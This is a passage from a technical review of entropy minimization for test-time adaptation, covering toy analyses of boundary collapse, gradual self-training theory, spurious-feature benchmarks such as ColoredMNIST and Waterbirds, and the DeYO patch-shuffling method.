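The loss at −1, where accuracy is 50 percent, is about half the loss at the correct boundary, where accuracy is 100 percent. A better optimizer would therefore not solve the problem, because the fault is in the objective. The loss approaches zero as the boundary moves left without limit, which is the simplest form of collapse.

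In this example, adaptation succeeds for shifts below 2 and fails above 2. With the exact entropy, the limit falls to about 1.62. The exact entropy has small gradients on undecided inputs, so once the boundary is very close to one class, the gradients from the more distant class can move it past the nearer one.

Re-estimating the mean would remove this shift before any entropy step. The target inputs have mean 3, and subtracting it puts the classes back at −2 and +2. Tent does something similar for each channel in its normalization layers, which may partly explain why new statistics alone account for so much of its improvement. Subtracting the mean would not remove a shift that moves the classes in different directions.

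### A wider gap inside a class

Overlap can mislead entropy minimization even if the source boundary is correct. In a second illustration, class A has two groups of inputs, at −4 and 0, and class B has one group at 1. Each group contains a third of the data, and the model predicts A to the left of a boundary and B to the right. A boundary at 0.5 classifies everything correctly and has a loss of 0.408. A boundary at −2 assigns the group at 0 to class B, which reduces accuracy to two thirds, but its loss is 0.107. The loss is lower there because the gap inside class A is four units wide, while the gap between the classes is only one.

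Gradient descent from 0.5 still settles close to the correct answer, at about 0.51. To reach −2, the boundary would have to cross the group at 0, where the loss rises to 0.462. The correct boundary is therefore still a local minimum, although lower minima exist elsewhere.

This protection depends on how many inputs lie at the boundary. Differentiating exp(−|x − b|) twice with respect to b gives the same function back, except at b = x, where the slope suddenly drops by 2. If f(b) is the density of target inputs at the boundary, averaging over the data gives

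L″(b) = L(b) − 2f(b).

Where the slope of L is zero, the boundary is at a local minimum if f(b) is less than L(b)/2 and at a local maximum if f(b) is greater than L(b)/2. The density between isolated groups is zero, so a boundary that stops there is stable.

Suppose each group is instead spread out as a Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the density at 0.5 is 0.058, below half the loss (0.208), and a local minimum remains nearby. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the density rises to 0.221, which exceeds half the loss (0.209), and the minimum disappears. A boundary at 0.5 still classifies about 97 percent of the inputs correctly, but it doesn't stay there. The two neighboring groups push it equally in opposite directions, and the distant group at −4 pushes it to the right. Descent then moves it past class B until the model labels every input A, and accuracy falls to 67 percent.

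The exact entropy has a rounded peak, which makes the boundary at 0.5 unstable even when the groups are single points, unless the model multiplies distances by at least a little more than 3 to obtain its scores. Whether entropy minimization keeps a correct boundary therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on the data.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, show that the sparsest point can be the wrong boundary even when each class forms a single cluster. In one of their examples, the classes are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, which is also the densest point of the unlabeled data. In the formula above, the density there is 0.242 and half the loss is 0.203. Because the density is larger, the best boundary is a local maximum of the loss, and descent starting on either side moves away from it.

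In another case, the classes have means 0 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 2. A sparse point does exist between them, but it lies too far towards the wider class. Ben-David and colleagues report errors of about 0.17 for the best boundary and 0.21 for the sparsest one. These figures appear to be sums of the two classes' error rates, so if the classes are equally common, the share of wrong predictions is half as large, about 8.5 and 10.8 percent. In a third case, with triangular densities, the sparsest boundary has nearly twice the error of the best one.

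### One large jump or several small ones

If the shift of 3 in the first illustration happens in three steps of 1, and descent finishes after each step, the boundary moves to 1, then 2, then 3, and classifies everything correctly throughout. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) develops this idea into a theory. Its algorithm, gradual self-training, labels the unlabeled data from the first intermediate stage with the current model, trains a new model on those pseudo-labels, and repeats this at each later stage.

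They first construct a case in which self-training fails when the data shift in one large step. Positive examples are at (1, 1) and negative examples at (−1, −1), and the source classifier uses only the second coordinate. In the target data, the positives move to (1, −1/3) and the negatives to (−1, 1/3), so the source classifier gets every example wrong. Self-training fits these wrong pseudo-labels perfectly, with zero loss on them and zero accuracy. Suppose instead that unlabeled data are also available from halfway through the shift, when the classes are at (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3). The source classifier still labels these correctly, and every classifier that fits those labels with the full margin also classifies the final positions correctly.

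The main theorem bounds the damage from a single step. It covers linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most R. Such a classifier can try to keep inputs at a distance of at least 1/R from its boundary, and this distance is the margin. The shift ρ is the largest distance that any input of either class has to move, and it must be smaller than the margin. The loss is the ramp loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction with full margin, rises as the margin shrinks, and stops at 1 for a wrong prediction. If the old model θ has loss L(θ, P) before the shift, then with probability 1 − δ the new model θ′ satisfies

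L(θ′, Q) ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] L(θ, P) + α* + [4BR + √(2 log(2/δ))]/√n.

Here α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier has on the new distribution Q, B limits the typical size of an input, and n is the number of unlabeled examples. An input that moves by ρ can cross the boundary only if its score was within ρR of zero, and a low initial loss limits how many inputs have margins that small. Most pseudo-labels are therefore correct. Each wrong one can add at most 1 to the ramp loss at each of two steps, when the new model fits the pseudo-labels and when the proof converts that fit into a loss on the true labels, which gives the factor of 2.

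Over T steps, the bound multiplies the initial loss by [2/(1 − ρR)]^(T+1). When shifts are half as large as the margin, the bracketed factor is 4. An initial loss of 1 percent then gives a bound of 64 percent after two steps and more than 100 percent after three, which guarantees nothing. However, the loss stays at zero if the classes are separable, the initial loss is zero, and unlabeled data are unlimited.

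The exponential growth in error that the proof allows can actually occur. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence in which inputs drift towards the boundary and then cross it in batches. The wrong pseudo-labels on inputs that have already crossed hold the boundary in place, so the next batch is also misclassified when it crosses. The error rises from 2 percent to 17 percent after eight small shifts, even though one fixed classifier would have been correct on every input throughout.

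A second theorem is closer to entropy minimization because it replaces pseudo-label training with an objective that depends only on the size of the score and falls as that size grows. The exact entropy and exp(−|t|) both meet this condition, though Kumar and colleagues name the hinge, ramp and logistic losses. The theorem assumes that the classes are round Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ, that the length of μ is never below B, and that each shift moves μ by at most B/4. If the source classifier is close to the best one and each update finds the lowest loss near the current weights, the classifier is optimal after every step, so errors do not accumulate. The search must stay near the current weights because the objective has other minima that correspond to bad classifiers. The result also assumes unlimited unlabeled data and does not prove that gradient descent finds the required minimum.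 Chen and colleagues note that the proof's symmetry argument depends on the round Gaussian shape.

The accompanying experiments compare direct and gradual adaptation on three data sets. The first has two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, the second has handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and the third has American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1973, which the model classifies by gender. The figures are mean target accuracies in percent over five runs.

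| Method | Gaussian | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

Direct self-training barely improves on the source model on any of the three data sets. On the first two, Kumar and colleagues gave it as many unlabeled target examples as the gradual method saw across all stages, so a lack of data does not explain the gap between the two methods. The order of the data matters most for the digits, where pooling the same stages gives only 38.0 percent accuracy.

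Gradual self-training also depends on the type of intermediate data. In a further test, each stage mixed nearly upright digits with a gradually growing share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, but no digits were rotated by angles in between. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5 percent accuracy, about the same as direct adaptation.

These experiments support the account of large shifts more strongly than they support entropy minimization as a remedy. The gradual method trains on hard pseudo-labels with dropout and batch normalization, and it discards the 10 percent least confident images at each stage. In a separate comparison on the digits, training on hard labels gave 83.8 percent, while training on the model's probabilities gave 44.1 percent. If a model trains to match its own fixed probabilities, the gradient is zero at the start because the model already matches them. In entropy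 minimization, by contrast, the probabilities change with the parameters, which sharpens the predictions.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) studies the same algorithm with a general loss function. It still assumes unlabeled data from every intermediate stage, which are not available when the shift is sudden.

### Limits for every method without labels

Some of these failures come from using entropy or a similar confidence objective. In the shift of 3, requiring the model to predict both classes equally often would exclude the collapsed boundary and leave the correct one. The pull towards sparse regions also comes from the objective, and another objective could favor a different pattern.

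Without the intermediate stage, the unlabeled target data in Kumar and colleagues' two-dimensional example fit two possibilities: the examples at (1, −1/3) could all be positive or all be negative. The classes are equally common and have the same gap in both cases. Any procedure that receives the source data and these inputs must produce the same classifier in either case (or the same distribution of classifiers if it uses randomness). Its expected accuracies in the two cases add up to 100 percent, so it cannot do better than chance in both. Without target labels, only an assumption about how the target relates to the source can favor one answer, whatever the objective. Gradual adaptation, for example, assumes that classes move by less than the margin from one stage to the next.

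Classical theory examines how far unlabeled data can reduce the need for labels. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that knows the distribution of unlabeled inputs exactly. When a threshold on the real line separates the classes perfectly, a learner without this knowledge needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ. A learner with it still needs about half as many. The proof stretches the line so that any continuous distribution of inputs becomes uniform. This leaves the threshold problem unchanged, so the distribution's peaks and gaps provide no general advantage. Similar limits hold for noisy labels and for unions of intervals, and Ben-David and colleagues conjecture that they hold for all classes of predictors. These theorems concern the number of labels, not adaptation from a source model, but they show that clear cluster structure is not sufficient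 in itself.

*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) presents a result against the belief that unlabeled data only slightly reduces the number of labels needed when no assumption links labels to inputs. The learner in that paper still receives some labels, so the result does not affect the argument about two opposite labelings.

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, show that unlabeled data can also help when clusters overlap. They assume that the input density jumps at the edge of each cluster and that the target varies smoothly within each region formed by those edges. The overlap between two clusters is its own region. With enough unlabeled data, a learner can find the edges and then use labels to fit each region separately. If the overlap is wide compared with the spacing of the unlabeled inputs, this learner has a smaller guaranteed error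 than any learner that uses only labeled data.

Their method looks for changes in density, whereas entropy minimization favors boundaries in low-density regions, so the result doesn't justify entropy minimization. The comparison also assumes far more than n^(2d) unlabeled examples for n labeled ones in d dimensions, so 100 labels in two dimensions require far more than 100 million unlabeled inputs.

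## Controlled experiments with a planted spurious feature

An experimenter who plants a spurious feature in a data set knows how often it matches the label and can measure whether a deep network relies on it more or less as it adapts. Chen and colleagues did this with colored digits and celebrity portraits, and entropy minimization raised accuracy in three of their four tests. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports harm from Tent on a different set of colored digits and on Waterbirds.

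### How experimenters plant the cue

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten numerals. Chen and colleagues give each image two color channels by multiplying it by a weight w for one channel and by 1 − w for the other, so w sets the hue. In their ten-class version, a source image of digit k has probability P of getting a random w between 0.1k and 0.1k + 0.1. Otherwise its w is random between 0 and 1, as it is for every target image. The digit's shape is the signal feature, and the hue is a spurious feature that correlates with the digit in the source data but not in the target data.

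Their two-class version separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and uses subtler hues on either side of an even mix. The hue leans toward the label's side in 90 percent of source images and in half of target images. ColoredMNIST, the version in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, has the same two classes but makes every digit plainly green or red. The color matches the class in 80 percent of training images and only 10 percent of test images, so this cue reverses. (The paper's appendix describes the test data of both its biased benchmarks as having "minimal or no spurious correlation", which is true of Waterbirds but not of ColoredMNIST.)

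CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to classify the person's gender. Chen and colleagues selected 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who are not blond as source data, so hair color predicts every source label. The target data are 57,000 unlabeled portraits with the collection's original mix of gender and hair color. Blond hair in CelebA is much more common among women than among men, so the source correlation weakly reverses in the target data.

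The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds cut out of one photo collection onto scenes from another. In the training data, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. In the test data, the background is unrelated to the class.

The table gives the approximate accuracy of a classifier that uses only the planted cue in the way the source data reward.

| Data set | Planted cue | Source | Target |
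|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class digits, P = 0.95 | hue | 95.5% | 10% |
| Ten-class digits, P = 0.97 | hue | 97.3% | 10% |
| Two-class digits | hue | 90% | 50% |
| CelebA | hair color | 100% | below 50% |
| ColoredMNIST | color | 80% | 10% |
| Waterbirds | background | 95% | 50% |

A cue that matches the label 10% of the time is at chance level with ten classes, but with the two classes of ColoredMNIST it is wrong 90% of the time.

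### Gains on digits and portraits

For the digit experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 20,000 labeled source images, then minimized entropy on 30,000 unlabeled target images and measured accuracy on 10,000 others. With P = 0.95, accuracy rose from 82 to 91 percent on the ten-class digits and from 94 to 96 percent on the two-class digits. On the ten-class digits, entropy minimization was also more accurate, for the same computing time, than pseudo-labeling that refreshed its labels only 3, 6 or 30 times.

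A convolutional network's accuracy on CelebA rose from 81 to 88 percent when Chen and colleagues trained it on the labeled source loss plus the entropy of its target predictions. The labels guard against collapse, since a constant answer would misclassify many of the labeled portraits. But hair color predicts all of those labels correctly, so they don't discourage the network from using it. The pressure to rely on hair color less had to come from the unlabeled portraits. In a random sample of corrected predictions, most portraits showed blond women, men with other hair colors, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles.

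Chen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on the two-class digits improved for the reason their theory gives. They recolored each of 10,000 test images 1,000 times and recorded how the difference between the two logits varied with color. According to the theory, adaptation should move an image's average logit difference further from zero, without changing its sign, and reduce the variation around that average. Both happened for 9,251 images. But adaptation changed only 435 predictions, making 349 right and 86 wrong, and the expected pattern held for 316 of those 435 images, or 73 percent. The theory therefore explains how the logit differences moved better than it explains the change in accuracy.

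Of the 86 new mistakes, 45 were of a kind that removing a spurious feature can produce. The network had misclassified the digit's shape, so the average score was on the wrong side, but the image's color happened to make the prediction correct. Adaptation reduced the influence of color and pushed the average further to the wrong side, so the prediction now followed the misclassified shape.

### The loss at a source correlation of 0.97

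With P = 0.97 instead of 0.95, the ten-class source model scored 98 percent on source data but only 72 percent on target data, and entropy minimization lowered the target accuracy to 67 percent. The two source sets differ very little. About 900 of the 20,000 training images have another digit's hue when P is 0.95, compared with about 540 when P is 0.97. A network loses accuracy by relying on hue only on these mismatched images.

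Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to poor starting accuracy. The result supports their requirement of a decent source model, but it also shows that mostly correct pseudo-labels aren't sufficient, since 72 percent were correct at the start. The errors depended on the hue rather than being random. The experiment tested only two values of P on these digits, so it doesn't locate the accuracy at which adaptation starts to fail. The successful run made 300 passes through the target data and the failed run made 50, so the damage did not require longer training.

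### Worst-group accuracy under Tent

Combining the two classes with the two values of the cue gives four groups, for example waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports it alongside average accuracy for the source model, Tent, four other existing methods and DeYO.

EATA and SAR minimize entropy only on predictions that already have low entropy, and SAR also looks for solutions that tolerate small parameter changes. MEMO makes many altered copies of an image and pushes the model toward a confident, consistent answer across them. SENTRY uses agreement between altered copies to decide which predictions to trust. All figures are percentages.

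| Method | ColoredMNIST average | ColoredMNIST worst group | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 63.40 | 20.05 | 83.16 | 64.90 |
| Tent | 57.06 | 9.80 | 82.95 | 54.14 |
| MEMO | 63.77 | 6.23 | 82.34 | 50.47 |
| SENTRY | 63.23 | 15.78 | 85.77 | 60.90 |
| EATA | 60.81 | 17.98 | 82.38 | 52.38 |
| SAR | 58.37 | 12.36 | 82.60 | 53.41 |
| DeYO | 78.24 | 67.39 | 87.42 | 73.92 |

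On Waterbirds, Tent lowers average accuracy by 0.2 points and worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points, so someone who monitored only the average would conclude that adaptation had done nothing. All five existing methods leave worst-group accuracy below the source model's on both data sets. This includes SENTRY on Waterbirds, even though it improves average accuracy there by 2.6 points.

The ColoredMNIST averages seem to be means of the four group accuracies rather than shares of all test images classified correctly. Nine in ten test images have a color that contradicts the label, and they divide about evenly between the classes. If the source model's 63.40 percent were its accuracy over all test images, and the worst group were one of the two contradicting groups, the other contradicting group would need an accuracy of at least 96 percent, which would be odd for a model that color misleads.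 If 63.40 percent is instead the mean of the group accuracies, and the model is nearly perfect wherever color and label agree, it is right on only about a third of the test images. It would then start below 50 percent accuracy on a reversed cue, where the linear theory predicts that entropy minimization moves in the wrong direction from the first step.

### Confident mistakes in the worst group

Methods such as EATA assume that low-entropy predictions are safer to learn from. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* tests this on the worst group of Waterbirds by sorting predictions into four entropy intervals. Predictions in the lowest-entropy interval were the least accurate.

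The paper illustrates the reason with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influence a predicted class. Among predictions with extremely low entropy, the maps for correct ones mostly highlight the bird, while the maps for incorrect ones put relatively more weight on the background. The maps cover only a handful of pictures, so they don't measure how often this explanation applies.

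A second test ranks the group's predictions from most to least trusted, accepts a growing share of them, and averages the error rate over all the shares. A random order would score about the same as the group's overall error rate, which is 35 percent for the source model. Ranking by entropy gives 56.3 percent, considerably worse than random, while ranking by DeYO's patch-shuffling score gives 14.75 percent.

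The worst group contains pictures whose background misleads the model, so the more the model relies on background, the more confident and the more wrong it becomes on them. When the background matches the bird, the same reliance makes it confident and right, so low entropy can still go with high accuracy over the whole test set. Adding an entropy filter to Tent changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 55.29 to 54.87 percent.

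### Why the two papers disagree

Much of the damage on ColoredMNIST probably comes from the reversal of the color cue. Chen and colleagues used a two-class digit dataset with the same classes and an even stronger correlation between hue and class in the source data, yet accuracy improved when the hue became noise. The comparison isn't exact, because their hues were subtler and their source model started at 94 percent.

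The Waterbirds result needs another explanation. The background becomes uninformative, as in the theory of Chen and colleagues, and the source model's average accuracy of 83 percent is about the same as in their successful runs on CelebA and the ten-class digits. Source labels don't explain the result either, because they used them during adaptation only for CelebA, and their digit results improved without them.

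The two papers also use different adaptation procedures. Chen and colleagues update the network's weights using the whole target training set at each step, over dozens or hundreds of passes, and then measure accuracy on new images. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* follows the usual test-time procedure, with one pass over batches of 64 images and updates only to the normalization layers. A single pass gives updates less time to accumulate, whether they help or harm. Restricting updates to the normalization layers may matter more, because it limits how far the model can suppress the background separately.

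The Waterbirds comparison also includes no result for updating the normalization statistics alone, so that update, rather than entropy minimization, may have caused some of the 11-point loss.

Class imbalance is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues' theory assumes equally common classes, but roughly three quarters of the Waterbirds pictures show landbirds. If adaptation moved borderline predictions toward "landbird", average accuracy would barely change and accuracy for waterbirds on land would fall, even if the model relied no more on the background. Accuracy for each of the four groups could separate the two explanations, because greater reliance on the background would also lower accuracy for landbirds on water, while a drift toward the larger class would raise it.

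The papers also measure success differently. Chen and colleagues report only average accuracy, and Tent would have looked harmless on Waterbirds by that measure. The corrected portraits suggest that their CelebA gains included people whose hair color had misled the model, but the averages cannot rule out a loss in another group.

None of these experiments changes one factor while holding the rest fixed. A small first experiment could be to run Tent on Chen and colleagues' two-class digits, first with random hues and then with reversed hues.

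### Selecting predictions by shuffling patches

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", keeps entropy as its loss but restricts which images contribute to it. For each image x it records the predicted class ŷ and the entropy H, and normally discards the image if H is above half the maximum. With two classes, that excludes predictions with a probability below about 0.89. It then applies the patch-shuffling test, using a four-by-four grid. With x′ as the shuffled image, the score is

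d = p_ŷ(x) − p_ŷ(x′).

DeYO discards the image if d is below a threshold. Each remaining image gets the weight

α = exp(H₀ − H) + exp(d),

where H₀ is a constant, so confident predictions and predictions that depend strongly on the arrangement of the image count for more. Finally, DeYO minimizes the weighted entropy by updating the normalization layers.

In the linear example from the theory, both pictures have a logit of 4.2, but shape contributes 0.6 of it in the first and 3.0 in the second. If shuffling removes exactly the contribution of shape, the probability falls from 0.985 to 0.973 for the first picture and to 0.769 for the second. A threshold of 0.2 on this drop, which DeYO uses in some experiments, rejects the first picture and accepts the second, even though their original entropy is the same.

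For ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds the threshold is 0.5. A probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it ends below 0.5, and with two classes the prediction then flips. If shuffling removes only shape, an image passes only when the remaining cues favor the other class. DeYO therefore learns mainly from pictures in which the bird's shape outweighs the background, such as a correctly classified waterbird on land. It rejects a correctly classified waterbird on water if the water alone would have led to the same prediction. It thus concentrates on the groups that the source data underrepresent, without using group labels.

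### How much DeYO gains, and from what

DeYO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 67.39 percent on ColoredMNIST and 73.92 percent on Waterbirds, well above the source model on both. It is the only method compared that exceeds 50 percent in the worst group of ColoredMNIST. Its average accuracy is also the highest on both datasets, 14.47 points above MEMO on ColoredMNIST and 1.65 points above SENTRY on Waterbirds. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* overstates these leads over the second-best results as 17.43 and 4.47 points, which are the differences from EATA and Tent.

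Experiments that add DeYO's parts one at a time show what each contributes to the worst group of Waterbirds:

| Variant | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tent | 55.29 |
| Tent with the shuffling filter | 66.58 |
| The same, with weights based on d | 72.88 |
| Full DeYO | 73.14 |
| Full DeYO without the entropy filter | 75.95 |

The shuffling filter undoes the damage from Tent but exceeds the source model's 64.90 percent by less than two points. Most of the gain over the source model comes from giving more weight to the selected pictures whose probability falls most. The entropy filter makes the result worse, which is consistent with the finding that entropy ranks this group badly. The threshold for d matters little between 0.2 and 0.7, where all tested values give between 71.67 and 74.80 percent, but a threshold of zero gives only 58.84 percent.

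The experimenters raised DeYO's learning rate fivefold on Waterbirds because it filters out so many of the images. DeYO and Tent were therefore compared at different step sizes. The larger steps could have increased DeYO's improvement, but they don't explain why its updates help the worst group while Tent's hurt it.

The source model still limits what adaptation can achieve. To make the source model depend less on the background, one experiment limited the final 150 of 200 rounds of source training to pictures that passed a shuffling test. Worst-group accuracy after adaptation rose more for Tent, from 52.90 to 58.72 percent, than for DeYO, from 74.18 to 77.66 percent.

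In 2026, Shamsi and colleagues used ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds as additional tests of a method that adapts several copies of the normalization parameters at once and combines their predictions. One variant tries to make the copies respond to different features of the input. (The printed formula for this variant subtracts the alignment between the copies' gradients from the loss, which would reward alignment, whereas the description requires adding it.) The gains they emphasize, between 1 and 4 points, are on corrupted ImageNet photographs without a planted cue. Diversity may not be enough when a planted cue is reversed, because every copy starts from the same source model and the method doesn't identify which copies rely on the cue.

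In their work, five runs of DeYO on blurred photographs arriving one at a time differed only in the random seed, yet ended with accuracies between 32.9 and 45.1 percent. That spread is a reason to repeat the DeYO experiments.

### Whether shape is the right cue

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* bases DeYO's assumption about shape on the importance of shape in human vision and cites earlier evidence that networks trained on ImageNet lean toward texture. ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds don't test this assumption, because both were built so that the label depends on an object with a recognizable outline and the spurious cue largely survives shuffling.

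Comparing other ways of altering the image gives some indication of what makes the test work. These are worst-group accuracies, in percent, from an experiment that varied only how the image was altered.

| Alteration | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle patches | 65.51 | 74.18 |
| Cover the center | 62.06 | 74.96 |
| Shuffle single pixels | 50.78 | 64.17 |
| Mix in eight mildly altered copies | 4.19 | 60.75 |

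Shuffling single pixels destroys the background along with the bird, and it gives no gain over the source model on Waterbirds. Covering the center of the image works as well on this dataset as shuffling patches, because the birds are in the middle. But covering a bird hides its plumage as well as its outline. The Waterbirds results therefore support removing the object while leaving the background, but they don't show that shape is a better cue than the bird's texture.

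Some classes can be recognized by texture alone. A photograph of corduroy cut into sixteen squares and shuffled still shows corduroy, and the same is true of tree bark and many kinds of tissue under a microscope. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that if a model predicts correctly from local features, shuffling leaves the prediction unchanged, so DeYO gives it a low score and would discard a good example. This happens to some extent even with ordinary objects. On ImageNet photographs with heavy simulated noise, a third of the low-entropy predictions that failed the shuffling test were correct.

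Losing good examples would only slow adaptation, but DeYO could also choose bad ones. This could happen if the two earlier pictures with a logit of 4.2 showed fabrics, with texture as the signal and the outline of the garment as a spurious cue whose correlation with the fabric had reversed. If texture contributed 3.6 and outline 0.6 in one picture, and texture 1.2 and outline 3.0 in the other, shuffling would lower the first probability by 0.01 and the second by 0.22. A threshold of 0.2 would then keep only the second picture, and an entropy step on it would strengthen the weight on outline more than the weight on texture. Neither paper includes a data set in which the label follows texture and the planted cue is a shape.

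## Experiments where the source model is mostly wrong

Entropy minimization sometimes improves a model that is wrong on most target inputs. In experiments on damaged photographs, some models that start below 10 percent accuracy improve severalfold, while others that start above 50 percent lose most of their accuracy. These results contradict the simple claim that a mostly wrong model should get worse because entropy minimization only sharpens what it already predicts. Theory suggests that it should, and accuracy on the ten-class colored digits does fall from 72 to 67 percent.

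### Adapting only on misclassified images

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) adapted a model using only images it had misclassified. They took ImageNet photographs with simulated Gaussian noise of severity 3 out of 5 and split them into an adaptation set and a holdout set. They made seven copies of the adaptation set, each with a different value of k between 1 and 50, and removed every image whose true class was among the model's top k guesses. Even with k = 1, every remaining image had a wrong pseudo-label at the start. They then ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the holdout set every ten steps.

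| Images removed from the adaptation set | Gain on the holdout set (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| True class was the model's first guess | 10.50 |
| True class was among its first ten guesses | 7.88 |

Removing the lowest-entropy images also barely reduced the gain, so in this setting Tent does not depend on the confident predictions that EATA and SAR select.

The result is surprising, but the model was more accurate than its adaptation set suggests. It classified about 45 percent of the full set correctly, so its features still separated many classes. Its wrong predictions also tended to have low confidence. The average entropy was 2.84 over all images and 1.85 over the correctly classified ones, which implies an average of about 3.65 over the misclassified ones. A uniform distribution over 38 classes has about the same entropy. On Waterbirds, in contrast, the worst errors were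 among the most confident predictions.

The number of classes matters too. If a two-class model is wrong on every image, its pseudo-labels are the exact reverse of the truth. With K equally common classes the damage depends on how the errors spread. Consider a linear classifier with one weight vector per class, trained on pseudo-labels. Let m_c be the average features of class c and m̄ the average over all classes. If each image gets a wrong label, drawn evenly from the other classes, the images labeled c have average features

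m̄ − (m_c − m̄)/(K − 1).

With correct labels the average would be m̄ + (m_c − m̄). The wrong labels therefore push the weights for class c in the wrong direction, but with only 1/(K − 1) of the strength, which is full strength for two classes and 1/999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Real errors are spread less evenly across classes, because models confuse similar ones.

This calculation explains why wrong labels might do little damage, but not why accuracy rises. The gain probably comes from parameters that all the images share. Gaussian noise disturbs every photograph in a similar way, so Tent may sharpen predictions by scaling down channels that respond mostly to noise. That would improve accuracy on the holdout set whatever labels the individual images had.

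### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Press and colleagues also ran Tent for 50,000 steps on a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, using ImageNet-C and two similar sets of corrupted images. Accuracy rose and then fell. To find out why, they examined the network's embeddings, the feature vectors fed to its final classification layer, for 16 classes.

They grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters and calculated two quantities. The silhouette score compares an embedding's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster,

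s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

and averages s over all embeddings. It approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. The second quantity, the shift distance, measures how far the clusters lie from the source data. It pairs each cluster center with the mean embedding of one class on clean ImageNet images, using the pairing with the smallest average distance, and reports that average.

The silhouette score increased in both phases in more than 98 percent of cases. While accuracy was rising, data sets with larger increases in the score tended to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the shift distance hardly changed. As accuracy later fell, the shift distance grew, and data sets where it grew more tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.79).

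Tight clusters therefore do not show that adaptation is still helping. Tent leaves the final layer fixed, so each region of the embedding space keeps the class that layer learned for it from source data. If a cluster drifts into the wrong region, the model gives all its members the wrong class, and their predictions stay confident because the cluster is tight.

The correlations do not establish that drift causes the errors, since both grow as adaptation continues, but a simulation in the same paper makes the account more plausible. Points in a mixture of Gaussians gather into the right clusters if the starting centers are good, but if the centers start displaced, the clusters look good at first and later mix the classes. This failure is more gradual than the one in the one-dimensional example, where the boundary moved the wrong way.

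Clustering could also explain the gains from misclassified images, because noisy pictures of the same object can resemble one another even when the classifier mislabels them all. But Press and colleagues measured the clusters while adapting on complete data sets, so they did not test this explanation directly.

### Gains from new statistics and gains from entropy

Heavier corruption leaves more errors for Tent to correct. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that, at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, Tent raises the average accuracy of a batch-normalized ResNet-50 from 18.0 to 43.1 percent. On impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy rises from 1.8 to 30.1 percent.

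Tent re-estimates the normalization statistics before it minimizes entropy, so part of the gain over 18.0 percent comes from the new statistics. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, report 31.4 percent for new statistics alone, with the same source accuracy and the usual batches of 64 images. Normalization would then account for 13.4 of the 25.1 points and entropy minimization for 11.7, though this split is approximate because it combines results from two papers.

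Entropy minimization contributes less on CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class counterpart with small images. Wang and colleagues tested it with a 26-layer residual network. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, repeated the comparison with a WideResNet. The table gives percent accuracy at severity 5.

| Data and network | Source | New statistics only | Tent |
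|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 26-layer network | 59.2 | 82.7 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

The entropy step accounts for almost half of the gain on ImageNet-C but only about a tenth on CIFAR-10-C. But with the WideResNet, the gain it added beyond that from new statistics grew steadily with corruption severity, from 0.5 points at severity 1 to 1.9 points at severity 5, which contradicts the idea that the step helps only strong models.

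New normalization statistics may also account for part of the gain in the exclusion experiment. Press and colleagues do not make clear whether their starting accuracy used the source statistics or new ones. If it used new ones, the entropy step produced the whole gain. If it used source statistics, normalization contributed the same number of points in every row of the first table, because each version of the model classified the same holdout images. If that contribution were 8 points, for example, the entropy step would have added 4.4 points with all images, 2.5 without the correctly classified ones, and nothing when the true class was outside the top ten. The misclassified images alone would then preserve 57 percent of the entropy step's benefit, compared with 85 percent when calculated from the raw gains.

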